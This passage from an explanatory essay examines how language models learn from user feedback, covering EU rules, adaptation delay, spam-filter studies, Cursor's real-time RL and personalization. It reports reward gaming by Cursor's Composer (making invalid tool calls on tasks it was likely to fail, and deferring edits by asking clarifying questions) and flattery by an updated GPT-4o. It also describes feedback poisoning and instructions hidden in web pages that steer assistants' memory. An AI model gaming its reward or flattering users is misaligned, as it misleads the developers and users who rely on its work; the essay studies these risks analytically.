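Article 15 requires developers of such systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Flattery that wins approval, and so trains the model to flatter more, looks like a loop of this kind, though it isn't clear that a regulator would call flattery a bias. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

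None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Both the American and the European rules depend on the manufacturer foreseeing how its system will change. That is reasonable for software that measures one thing, since the manufacturer can name the measure and set a limit. Foreseeing changes is much harder when the system learns from the public. A plan that listed only the measurements OpenAI was making in April 2025 would have allowed the GPT-4o update.

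CERRE describes another problem that testing the updated model alone would miss. In its example, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's surgical risk, and two other systems use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set the threshold for ward alarms. The supplier retrains the risk software on more recent patients, within a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate. But the estimates now mean something slightly different, so the other two systems may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

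The European exception mostly doesn't apply to general-purpose chatbots, because they haven't gone through a conformity assessment and so have no approved starting point against which to judge a later change. CERRE also finds the Act unclear on staged release. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but general-purpose models appear to have none. Under a strict reading, a small trial of an unfinished update could therefore count as a full release, which would discourage developers from running one.

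## The cost in adaptation speed

A review holds back an update's benefits as well as its faults. Adaptation delay is the time between an event during deployment and the release of a model that has learned from it. For example, if a software library renames a function and users start correcting the model's outdated code, the delay lasts from their corrections until a version trained on them is released.

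### Calculating the delay

Suppose a developer releases an update every $T$ days and spends $L$ days training and reviewing it after freezing the data. On the day of release, the newest data in the model is $L$ days old. By the time the next version replaces it, that data is $L+T$ days old. Over the whole cycle, the average age is

$$L+\frac{T}{2}.$$

If the developer freezes a batch every $T$ days and releases the updated model $L$ days later, a correction that arrives at a random moment waits an average of $T/2 + L$ days.

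For example, a developer who releases every 90 days after a 30-day review has an average delay of $30+45=75$ days. One who releases every five hours and needs three hours for training and tests has an average delay of 5.5 hours.

The review accounts for less than half of the 75 days. If the developer kept the 30-day review but released every week, the average delay would fall to 33.5 days. But about four batches would be under review at any time, and each would build on a version that nobody had approved yet. If reviewers rejected one batch, the developer would have to retrain the later versions without it.

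Restricting examples or users causes a further delay, because the developer has to wait longer for enough data. If a model needs $N$ examples to learn something, users supply $r$ a day and the developer admits a fraction $q$ of them, collecting enough takes

$$\frac{N}{qr}\ \text{days}.$$

The unusual programming library mentioned earlier received 200 ratings a day, and a 1% audit kept only two of them. Collecting 100 examples then takes 50 days instead of half a day, plus the release cycle. On rare subjects, strict vetting can slow a model's adaptation about as much as a quarterly release schedule does.

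How much a delay matters depends on how fast the subject changes. A model that is 75 days out of date does arithmetic as well as ever, but it may be useless for questions about software released last month. Estimating the harm from a delay requires measuring how performance declines as feedback gets older.

### Spam filters that get late feedback

Spam filters often learn in batches too. Cormack (2008) notes in his survey *Email Spam Filtering* that periodic updates are common when learning from new spam takes a lot of computation or human work. A reviewed update to a language model takes both computation and human work.

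The most carefully controlled measurements come from the spam track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on the same data. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, by Cormack, describes a test of delay in which filters sorted messages one at a time in the order they had arrived. Under immediate feedback, a filter received the correct label as soon as it had classified a message. Under delayed feedback, the label came a random number of messages later, averaging 500 to 1,000 depending on the mail collection, or several days' worth of mail. Only the timing of the labels differed between the two tests.

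The main error measure was the probability that a filter would rate a random spam message as less spam-like than a random legitimate one. This measure doesn't depend on the filter's threshold for calling a message spam. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) reports results for nine filters on four mail collections, and delay increased the error in 34 of the 36 comparisons. Both exceptions involved one person's private mail. On the public English collection, the error of the best filter, OSBF-Lua, rose from 0.054% to 0.167%. The increases on that collection ranged from a quarter to fourfold, and the typical filter's error doubled.

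Some of that increase probably reflects a slow start, because a filter with an empty memory had to sort hundreds of messages before it got much feedback. The smallest increase on the English collection, from 0.156% to 0.196%, was for a filter from Humboldt University that had already been trained extensively. Language models are also trained extensively before release, so late feedback might hurt them less than it hurt most of these filters, although one filter is weak evidence for this.

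The 2007 tests were closer to a quarterly release. Cormack (2007), in *TREC 2007 Spam Track*, announced that the test would emphasise long stretches of mail with no feedback, to simulate users who don't report errors. The public collection contained 75,419 messages that reached one server over three months. According to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, filters in the "delay" test got feedback on only the first 10,000 messages. If mail arrived at a steady rate, they stopped learning after about 12 days and sorted the remaining 11 weeks of mail without further updates.

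In another test, the filters sorted everyone's mail but got labels only for the 30,388 messages addressed to one recipient. This modelled a case where some users never report errors, according to the *Proceedings* (2007) of NIST, the US standards agency that hosts TREC.

The table compares a filter from the University of Waterloo (results in NIST's *wat* summaries) with one from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia (*ijs* summaries).

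| Filter | Messages with feedback | Good mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterloo | All | 0.29% | 0.07% |
| Waterloo | First 10,000 | 0.58% | 0.08% |
| Waterloo | One recipient's | 0.52% | 1.68% |
| Jožef Stefan | All | 0.44% | 0.20% |
| Jožef Stefan | First 10,000 | 0.48% | 3.06% |
| Jožef Stefan | One recipient's | 0.89% | 3.91% |

According to NIST's figures, when feedback stopped, the Waterloo filter missed hardly any more spam but blocked twice as much good mail, while the other filter went from missing 98 spam messages to missing 1,535. Delay hurt the Waterloo filter much more on a private mail collection, where NIST recorded it blocking 1.67% of good mail with immediate feedback and 11.83% with delayed feedback. Moving the cutoff would not have fixed this, because the error measure that ignores the cutoff also rose tenfold.

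The single-recipient results are more surprising, because both filters missed more spam than when they had stopped learning after 10,000 messages, even though the recipient supplied three times as many labels as the "delay" test did and continued for the whole three months. A few days of labels on everybody's mail apparently helped the filters more than months of labels on one person's mail. On the measure that ignores the cutoff, the Waterloo filter's error was 0.0086% after the early stop and 0.0516% with one person's labels (the second figure is from NIST's summary). NIST recorded a smaller difference in the same direction for the Slovenian filter.

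If a developer's trusted users all do similar things, the model could learn less about everyone else than it would from broader data that is months old. One recipient is an extreme case, and a random panel like Hotmail's would cover far more kinds of mail. A small number of well-chosen labels can also be enough. When filters could request labels for only 1,000 messages, the best Waterloo variant blocked 0.29% of good mail and missed 0.09% of spam, which was almost as good as its results with full feedback. But the other variants missed between 1.27% and 5.64% of spam, according to NIST, so the choice of messages mattered a lot.

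These comparisons favor fast learning. The baseline assumes a user who labels every message correctly and immediately, which Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, call an idealisation in their own earlier tests. Real feedback is late and incomplete even when the operator accepts all of it. The comparisons also included no attackers casting false votes, so they measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but not their benefits.

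### Why click prediction is a poor guide

Companies that predict clicks have measured how much fresh data helps on their own services. Xinran He and colleagues at Facebook reported in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) that retraining daily instead of weekly reduced the model's prediction error by about 1%. In *Monolith* (2022), engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, found that a recommendation model predicted clicks slightly better when they updated the live version every 30 minutes instead of every five hours.

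A 1% improvement can be worth a lot of money to an advertising business, but these results probably exaggerate what a language model loses by waiting. New ads and videos appear all the time, and a click model has little data on an item until people have had a chance to click on it. Most requests to a language model, such as for help with a cover letter or a quadratic equation, have good answers that don't change from week to week. Questions about new software or current events are more like click prediction, though a model can often look those answers up.

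Models that predict clicks also get a clear signal within seconds. A user may take days to discover that a language model's advice was bad, and a faster release cycle doesn't shorten that delay.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programming falls in between, since tools change quickly and users soon show whether they want the code. Cursor has made the most detailed public case for fast updates. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions. (RL is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also used for GPT-4o.) Cursor first used the approach on Tab, which suggests code as the user types.

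In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from people's sessions with the current model. It turns their reactions into reward signals, uses these to update all the model's weights, and tests the new version on several evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

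Cursor tested Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported three changes:

- The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often.
- Users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.
- Latency, the time people wait for a response, fell by 10.3%.

These are Cursor's own figures, published without margins of error or the underlying rates. They suggest that learning from users improved the product, but they don't show that the five-hour cycle contributed to the improvement. Cursor didn't compare this cycle with a weekly one trained on the same data, so weekly updates might have achieved most of the same gains. It also didn't compare open feedback with a restricted version.

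Jackson and colleagues give a reason to expect faster updates to help. Fast updates keep the training data "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the responses. A reaction to the current model's code is direct evidence about what that model should do differently, while a reaction to last month's model may concern a mistake the current one no longer makes. They say the signal is noisy even with on-policy data, and learning from it takes large batches. Older data would make learning harder still, and could reinforce a habit past the point where doing so improves the model.

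A developer can reduce this cost of large offline batches. The copy in training could write new responses to stored requests, and paid raters or an automated test could judge them. The data would then match the copy's current behaviour without the copy talking to the public. But the developer would lose the real user's reaction, which is what Cursor most wants. Its engineers find the computer that runs the code much easier to simulate than the person who asked for it.

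Cursor's training also went wrong in two ways, one of which involved tool calls. These are commands, such as reading a file or running a program, that its model Composer uses to act on a user's request. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model wasn't penalized for failures in those examples. It therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

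The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are often appropriate, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

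Slow drift of this kind builds up quickly when releases are frequent. With a release every five hours, an editing rate that fell by half a percent each time would halve in a month.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is easier to catch with real users than in simulated training, because people who want working code will complain, whereas a cheating model in simulation just gets a higher score. The argument holds for faults that users can see, but not for hidden ones, such as the false booking confirmations in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, or code that skips a security check. The user keeps such code, and Cursor's reward counts it as a success.

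Five-hour updates may become less useful as coding tools take on longer jobs. Composer's users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects future tools to work in the background and get user feedback only every few hours or less often. That feedback would be clearer, because people would be judging finished work, but the model would have to wait longer to learn from it.

### Getting more out of each example

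A developer could be more selective about training examples if the model learned more from each one. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores a deployed model's recent conversations and trains on each of them several times. The training adjusts a small set of added weights, which the system loads into the live model while the model keeps running.

Fallah and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model, playing a hostile user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The hostile model changed tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. An automated check decided whether Qwen3-8B had kept to the rules. The 100 scenarios were split into five groups of 20, and the researchers tested Qwen3-8B on all five after it had trained on each one.

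Before any training, the attacks reduced the model's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. With the best training method, which could also learn from written feedback, the final model succeeded 75.2% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes scenarios the model had trained on. On groups of scenarios it hadn't trained on yet, the average was 61.2%, still more than twice the starting rate. The two other training methods averaged about 37% on those groups.

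Reusing old conversations helped up to a point. With one of the weaker methods, performance improved as Fallah and colleagues let conversations stay in use for up to 25 updates, and training collapsed at 50. The reason is the mismatch that Cursor's engineers describe. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the probability that the model gave to a piece of its response when it wrote it, and $p$ the probability that the model in training gives to it now. The training methods compute

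$$\rho=\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

and maximise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The clip function keeps $\rho$ within $\epsilon$ of 1. Take $\epsilon=0.2$ and a good response that has become 50% more likely since the model wrote it. Then $\rho=1.5$, the expression stays at $1.2A$ however much more likely the response becomes, and the example has nothing left to teach. The limit prevents the model from chasing stale evidence too far, but it also means that old data gradually loses its value.

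Reusing vetted data could recover some of the adaptation speed lost to vetting, since a model would learn more from 1,000 carefully checked examples if it trained on each of them 25 times. However, it would also train 25 times on any poisoned example that passed the check.

CLaaS is a small prototype, and its feedback came from an automated check that no user could influence. Fallah and colleagues say that training once in advance can't solve a problem in which the attacker keeps adapting, but they didn't run that comparison or train on the same 100 scenarios in a single offline batch. Their experiment shows that a model can learn quickly from a few dozen conversations, but not how much it would lose by learning from them a month later.

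### Who benefits from the wait

A long delay leaves known faults in place. If a fault causes 1,000 bad answers a day and only training on users' corrections can fix it, a 75-day delay results in 75,000 bad answers, compared with about 230 for a 5.5-hour delay.

Slower adaptation also helps attackers. Someone who finds a way to talk a model out of its rules can reuse the method until the next release and share it with other people. The hostile user in CLaaS lost most of his advantage against a defender that kept learning.

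Developers can fix some problems without retraining, though. They can block an account, filter certain requests or rewrite the system prompt, as OpenAI did on the night it decided to withdraw its flattering update. They can also train a targeted fix on examples their own staff wrote, without waiting for the next batch of user data. The 75 days apply only to what the developer can't learn or fix another way.

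But fast updates also help poisoners. An attacker who submits false ratings can check whether they worked four times a year if releases are quarterly, and 1,752 times if there is a release every five hours. With the faster schedule, he can also adjust his ratings the same day. Bose and colleagues assumed an attacker who watches the model change throughout training, and a short release cycle brings real attackers closer to being able to do that.

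Fast updates also leave less time to notice a bad one before release. Suppose one in 20 quarterly updates is bad and withdrawing it takes three days. Users then have a bad model for an average of 0.6 days, or about 14 hours, a year. If the developer instead releases every five hours and replaces each bad update in the next cycle, keeping to the same 14 hours allows about three bad updates a year out of 1,752. The automated tests would have to be good enough that only about one in 600 released updates is bad.

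That comparison is unfair to fast cycles in one respect, because five hours of learning will usually change a model less than three months of learning will. A small mistake that lasts five hours may not matter much. But the calculation assumes that somebody recognises a bad update within five hours, and OpenAI took about three days to act on flattery that users were openly mocking. Faults that take longer to notice would persist through many releases, and each new version would learn from conversations with a faulty one.

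The case for fast adaptation is strongest where automated tests catch most serious faults soon after they appear. Tests are more likely to do this for code than for advice, and more likely to do it for code that crashes than for code that is insecure.

### Giving the model new text instead

A model can be given some of what it would learn from use as text, with no change to its weights. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. A model with a long context (the amount of text it can take in at once) can read hundreds of pages or examples along with the question. A memory feature saves notes from earlier conversations and supplies them in later ones. The model can then use new information once the text is saved or indexed, which can take minutes.

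Spam filters have long relied partly on outside sources. In Cormack's survey, these include blacklists and reports from other users, which a filter consults along with its own memory of past messages. An operator can add an address to a blacklist without retraining anything.

Retrieval suits facts that somebody can write down. If a library renames a function, the developer can add the new documentation to the searchable collection that afternoon, and the model can read it when a user asks. A reviewer can check one page of documentation far more easily than thousands of ratings that imply the same correction. Updating the weights has little advantage here, as long as the search finds the right page and the model follows it over what it learned in training.

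Adding text to the prompt has been less effective at changing how a model behaves under pressure. Fallah and colleagues also tried putting examples from earlier scenarios in the prompt instead of training on them. The model then succeeded in 28.3% of new scenarios, compared with 61.2% under the best form of training. Its final score was 24.1%, slightly below its starting score of 27.2%, so the examples had essentially no effect. The model was small and faced an unusually persistent opponent, and today's largest models may well make better use of such examples.

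Elsewhere, written advice has helped a lot. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, a single useful edit to the advice file more than doubled the model's validation score. The results may differ because the models had to learn different things. Advice on how to do a task may fit into a few sentences, but resisting a skilled manipulator for a whole conversation seems to be more of a habit. The model in CLaaS already had its rules in writing when the attacks began.

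Text can also carry an attack, as the bad rule in Koh and colleagues' file did, and anyone who can edit a web page might plant one for a retrieval system to find. A developer who lets users write to a shared memory still has to decide which entries to accept. But text is easy to repair, and a reviewer can read every line before the model uses it. For a developer who restricts weight updates, text is therefore the safer place for information that can't wait for the next release.

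## The cost in personalization

Some feedback shouldn't go into a shared release, fast or slow, because other users want the opposite. Spam filters had this problem with gray mail, which some recipients want and others consider spam. Suppose 12 of 20 people mark a shop's newsletter as spam and the other eight mark it as wanted. A shared filter will be wrong for eight people if it blocks the newsletter and for 12 if it delivers it. Better vetting doesn't help, because all 20 labels are correct.

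Chang and colleagues tried treating the disagreement as error by giving all near-identical messages the label that most recipients chose. This barely improved their filter when they changed the training labels. Its score rose much more when they changed the test labels, but only because the minority's objections no longer counted as errors. A developer who tests a language model against majority ratings could hide its failures for the minority in the same way.

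### What personal filters gained

The Hotmail researchers' remedy was to keep one shared filter for content and add a single number for each user, the share of that user's past mail that was spam. The combined filter computes

$$\text{odds of spam}=\frac{o_c\,o_u}{o_0},$$

where $o_c$ is the odds based on the message's words, $o_u$ the odds based on the user's number, and $o_0$ the odds for mail in general. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so $o_0=1$, and the words of a newsletter leave the content filter undecided, so $o_c=1$. For someone who marks 80% of their mail as spam, the odds are 4 to 1 and the filter blocks the newsletter. For someone who marks 20%, the odds are 1 to 4 and the filter delivers it. If a user has never labelled anything, $o_u$ equals $o_0$ and only the content counts.

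Chang and colleagues tested this on 1.9 million messages to 197,183 people, all from internet addresses whose earlier mail had divided recipients. With both filters set to block 10% of good mail, the content filter caught 38.2% of the spam and the combined filter caught 60.8%. That is a large gain from one number that doesn't record which newsletters a person likes. Some of the gain may not reflect taste, since some people receive more spam than others. No mail service would accept losing 10% of good mail overall, but these messages were the hardest to sort.

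The personal number also lets the operator safely use reports from the ordinary "report junk" button, which Microsoft considered too unreliable to count fully in a shared filter. A spammer who lies about his mail changes only what arrives in his own inbox. In a simulation where users reported only one in five of the spam messages they received, the share of spam caught still rose from 37% to 43%.

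Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, gave Yahoo's users a much richer personal filter. It scores a message as

$$(w_0+w_u)\cdot x,$$

where $x$ counts the words in the message, $w_0$ holds the shared weight of each word, and $w_u$ holds the recipient's own adjustments. To learn both at once, the system enters every word twice, once as it is and once with the recipient's ID attached. The word "mortgage" can then count towards spam for most people and against it for a mortgage broker.

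A separate weight for each of 400,000 users and each of 40 million distinct words would mean 16 trillion possible weights. To save memory, the researchers used a hash function, a fixed formula that assigns each word to one of a limited number of slots. Words in the same slot share a weight. With only about four million slots, a filter that combined shared and personal weights left 30% less spam in inboxes than a purely shared one, when both filters were set to block 1% of good mail.

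The data came from 3.2 million emails, an average of only eight per user. With enough slots, the few people who labelled a lot of mail received less spam, and so did people who had labelled little or nothing. Attenberg and colleagues attribute this to the personal weights absorbing individual quirks, so that the shared weights better reflect what people agree on.

The personal weights also absorbed some malicious feedback. When the researchers gave random labels to the mail of 20% or 40% of users in a public collection, the combined filter did better than the shared one, again given enough slots. But random labels are not a coordinated attack, and the protection develops only as an account keeps voting and its personal weights adjust to its odd opinions. A new account's first vote changes the shared weight of each word as much as it would without personal weights, so a spammer with thousands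 of accounts that vote once each would avoid most of the protection.

### Preferences, facts and safety rules

People also disagree about language models' answers. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model write two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that followed the asker's known preferences and one that deliberately avoided them. Human reviewers gave both kinds average scores above 4.5 out of five for accuracy. For meeting the asker's preferences, the first kind averaged above 4.8 and the second below 1.5.

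Ma and colleagues then had reward models, which predict how good a response is, choose between the answers without information about the user. The best model's highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could choose correctly without that information whenever a user wanted what most people want. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful in general, which probably made the choice easier.

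A useful way to tell feedback about a user's preferences from feedback about facts is to ask whether it would be right for another person who asked the same question. "Make it shorter" suits the user who wrote it but not somebody who wants detail. "That function has a new name" is right for everyone who uses the current version of the library. A safety rule, such as refusing to help someone break into a neighbour's email, shouldn't depend on how much the user dislikes it.

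Restricting updates to the shared weights sacrifices little personalization in the first case, provided that the developer still allows personal updates, which change the model only for the user or organization whose data produced them. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of personalizing Llama-2-7B, an older open model, without changing the weights that users share. On a task where the model had to tag films as a particular person would, it was right 47.0% of the time without personalization. Adding that person's past choices to the prompt raised this to 55.2%, and a small set of private weights raised it to 61.9%. On sorting news articles, which depends less on personal taste, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.7% with past choices in the prompt and to 80.1% with private weights.

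When updates stay personal, factual corrections don't reach other users. If a thousand users correct the same function name in their own copies, the next user still gets the old name. Those corrections belong in the shared model, or in documentation it can search, after somebody has checked them.

It is hard to tell from a rating alone whether a user objects to an answer's style or its content. A thumbs down on a long answer about mixing two medicines could mean that the answer was too long or that it was dangerous. Written comments help, since a developer could use "too long" directly to update the model for that user and send "this is wrong" to a reviewer. If there is no comment, the developer could use the thumbs down to adjust only the style of that user's answers.

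### Where to keep a personal update

A memory feature can store facts and any preference that someone can write down, such as "prefers metric units". The notes lengthen every prompt that uses them, so those answers cost slightly more to produce. Users can read and delete their notes, and one user's notes reach another only if the service mixes up their files.

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a developer trains while leaving the original ones alone. The usual kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

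$$W+BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of eight, $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) proposed giving every user such an adapter on top of one shared model. It can pick up habits that are hard to describe, such as how somebody phrases a headline, and it has no effect on other users as long as the server loads the right one.

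Adapters complicate serving. A server normally saves time by running many users' requests through the model together. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that the server can still batch the multiplication by $W$, but can't merge different users' adapters into the same multiplication. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that cloud providers get around much of this problem with special software, and puts a typical adapter at about 1% of the model's size. In its example, each adapter takes up 2 GB, so 500 need a terabyte. A provider can manage that for 500 corporate customers, but can't keep an adapter for everyone who uses a chatbot.

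Personal adapters can be far smaller. The table uses figures from *SPRInG* (Sui et al., 2026) and *User as Engram* (Li, 2026). The papers used different models, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| What the service stores for each user | Size per user | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Eight numbers that adjust shared components | 16 bytes | 16 MB |
| Edits to a lookup table inside the model | 88 KB | 88 GB |
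| Past text for retrieval | 0.3 MB | 300 GB |
| Small private adapter | 6.2 MB | 6.2 TB |
| Larger private adapter | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |

Li proposed the lookup table because adapters can make a model worse at predicting unrelated text. When Li trained adapters to store facts about 20 invented users in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the model's prediction error on unrelated text more than tripled. An adapter applies to everything the model reads, whether or not it concerns the user's facts. Li's alternative writes each fact to a few rows of a table that the model consults only when certain words appear, and the error on unrelated text hardly changed. But this method requires a model built with such a table. Li also trained each adapter for 1,500 steps per fact, which probably made the damage worse. On four stronger models, with a different training recipe, adapters improved average performance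 on questions that required reasoning about a user's facts, and they harmed at most 20% of users.

The eight numbers come from a method that Sui and colleagues propose. It first learns 32 reusable adjustments from one group of users. For a new user, it uses that person's history to select likely candidates, combines four of them to suit each request, and applies the eight numbers as a final correction. This did slightly better than private adapters on all six tasks, and reached 64.5% on the films. The researchers also found that 32 directions learned from some users' adapters accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, so much of what a private adapter stores is apparently not specific to its user.

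A service could also condition a reward model on the user, so that it predicts how that particular person would rate a response. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden description of the user for this purpose. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a simpler formula. User $i$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

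$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_j\lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y),$$

and the probability that the user prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The functions $\phi_j$ are the same for everyone, and only the weights $\lambda_{ij}$ are personal.

Suppose there were two such functions, one for brevity and one for warmth. One answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. A user with a weight of 2 on brevity and 0 on warmth would have a 77% chance of preferring the first answer. With the weights reversed, the chance would be 20%. The functions the method learns may not have such clear meanings.

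To estimate the weights, the system shows a new user 10 to 20 pairs of answers, chosen to be as informative as possible, and asks which answer in each pair they prefer. It then steers the language model towards high-reward answers during generation, without changing the model's parameters. Real users preferred the results to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This approach suits tastes in style much better than facts, because the reward model can only re-rank what the language model is able to write. Personal reward models also need much improvement. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, methods trained for personalization scored between 49% and 68%, below the best general model, although the benchmark had only one question per user and some of the methods normally use several.

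Both designs learn their shared parts from other people's data. An attacker who poisoned the 32 adjustments or the functions $\phi_j$ could affect everyone who relies on them later. The developer can train those parts on vetted data and then freeze them, so unchecked feedback can change only the eight numbers or the personal weights.

### Learning from a user's replies

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained personal agents on their users' replies. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, and OpenClaw is an open-source one. A second model reads each reply and scores the agent's previous response as good, bad or neutral, so users don't have to rate anything. A repeated question, for instance, suggests that the first answer failed.

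Where a reply also explains what to change, the second model turns it into a short hint. Suppose a user complains about bold text. The system adds "avoid bold text" to the original prompt and calculates how likely each piece of the response would have been with that hint. For a piece $v$, training depends on

$$d_v=\log\frac{p_{\text{hint}}(v)}{p(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability without the hint. If the hint reduces the probability of a bold marker from 50% to 5%, then $d_v=-2.3$, and training makes the marker less likely. The system limits $d_v$ to between $-1$ and 1, because extreme values made training unstable.

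Wang and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter model on three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent succeeded once it satisfied a user with its first response, without being told what the user liked, in three sessions in a row. The table shows the average number of sessions this took over five trials, and includes results with two memory tools, Mem0 and Cognee.

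| Simulated user | Training, one shared model | Training, separate models | Mem0, separate | Cognee, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| Average | 10.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Training was faster than saving notes only when the three users shared a model rather than each having their own. Sharing is what lets one user's feedback change another user's agent. On these figures, giving each user a separate model made learning about 45% slower.

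That number probably wouldn't hold for users who disagree. The three simulated users gave the agent different jobs, so one model could satisfy all of them, and the researchers suspect that their goals reinforced one another. Two students who wanted opposite formats for the same homework would conflict more, as users do over gray mail. The preferences were also easy to detect, since grading counted as detailed if it was long enough and a comment counted as friendly if it included phrases such as "well done!".

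The change can still be large. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reported that the agent's score for matching the student's wishes rose from 0.17 to 0.76 in eight training steps. Wang and colleagues used eight GPUs to run, judge and train this small model, far more hardware than a text file of notes would need.

### What isolation leaves open

Keeping each user's updates separate stops the attack that spammers used on shared filters, because an attacker who submits a hundred poisoned ratings worsens only his own model. It also protects confidential information. If a company's employees discuss a planned takeover with a shared model that learns from them, a competitor might later be able to get the model to reveal the plan.

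But some people want a model that behaves badly. Someone could train a personal copy to stop refusing requests for malware, which would harm people who never used the model. The developer therefore has to test personal updates for safety as well. Testing a million updates a week would take about 100 machines if each automated test ran for one minute, which is affordable, but about 60,000 if each ran for ten hours. Memory avoids retesting the weights because it stores notes in the prompt and leaves the shared weights as the developer tested them, though the notes can still change how the model behaves.

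Flattery may get worse when updates are personal. In a shared model, other people's ratings might counteract it, though they did not in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. In a personal copy, all the feedback comes from the person who enjoys the flattery. A reward model conditioned on the user could add to the problem, since it is designed to predict what that person will approve of. Limiting personal updates to length, tone, format and the like would reduce this risk but not remove it, because tone can also be flattering.

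Personal memory can also take in text that the user never wrote. Assistants read web pages, emails and shared documents, and security researchers have repeatedly shown that instructions hidden in them can steer an assistant. If the assistant saves such an instruction as a note about the user, it can affect every later conversation. For example, a hidden line in a hotel's web page might become "the user prefers this hotel chain", which looks like an ordinary preference. The user could delete that note from a list, but couldn't delete the same preference from an adapter's weights.

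Bad data is a more serious problem when a model learns from few examples. Wang and colleagues' system runs a training step after every 16 examples, so one bad example makes up 6% of that step. They warn that misleading corrections and malicious instructions could poison such a model, and that a model full of someone's private information is an attractive target.

Organizations usually want one copy of the model for all their staff, which brings back the problem of shared updates on a smaller scale. Suppose 200 employees train a company's purchasing assistant, and one of them consistently rewards answers that recommend a friend's firm. He has a verified account and a good record, and his colleagues may never ask about that kind of supplier. A shared copy could also reveal the personnel department's conversations to the whole company. An organization can discipline an employee more easily than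 a chatbot provider can punish an anonymous user, but it still has to notice the misconduct.

### Whose tastes become the default

Personal updates can't help people who don't give feedback. Attenberg and colleagues observed that a few users labelled a lot of mail, most labelled very little, and many labelled none. If chatbot users are similar, most of them will get something close to the shared model's default behaviour. If only trusted raters train that model, everyone will start with a model that reflects those raters' tastes.

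Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers, but most of the trusted raters are specialists who like long ones. The shared model will learn to write long answers, leaving 60% of users dissatisfied. If the raters resembled the users, it would learn to write short answers, and the other 40% would be dissatisfied. As long as everyone receives the same style, no choice of raters can leave fewer than 40% of users dissatisfied. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites a growing body of work that also argues that a single aggregate preference isn't enough when users disagree systematically.

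People disagree about some language tasks. *PEFT-U* (2024) collected more than 13 such tasks, with judgments from over 15,000 people. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement was below 0.5 on every task. The researchers chose tasks with this much disagreement, so the scores don't show how common such disagreement is.

PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers and includes information about each rater. It focuses on values and controversial subjects, where its creators expected people from different cultures to disagree, so it isn't a guide to everyday requests such as fixing a spreadsheet. A developer could use data like this to check whether its trusted raters make the same choices as people from groups not represented among them.

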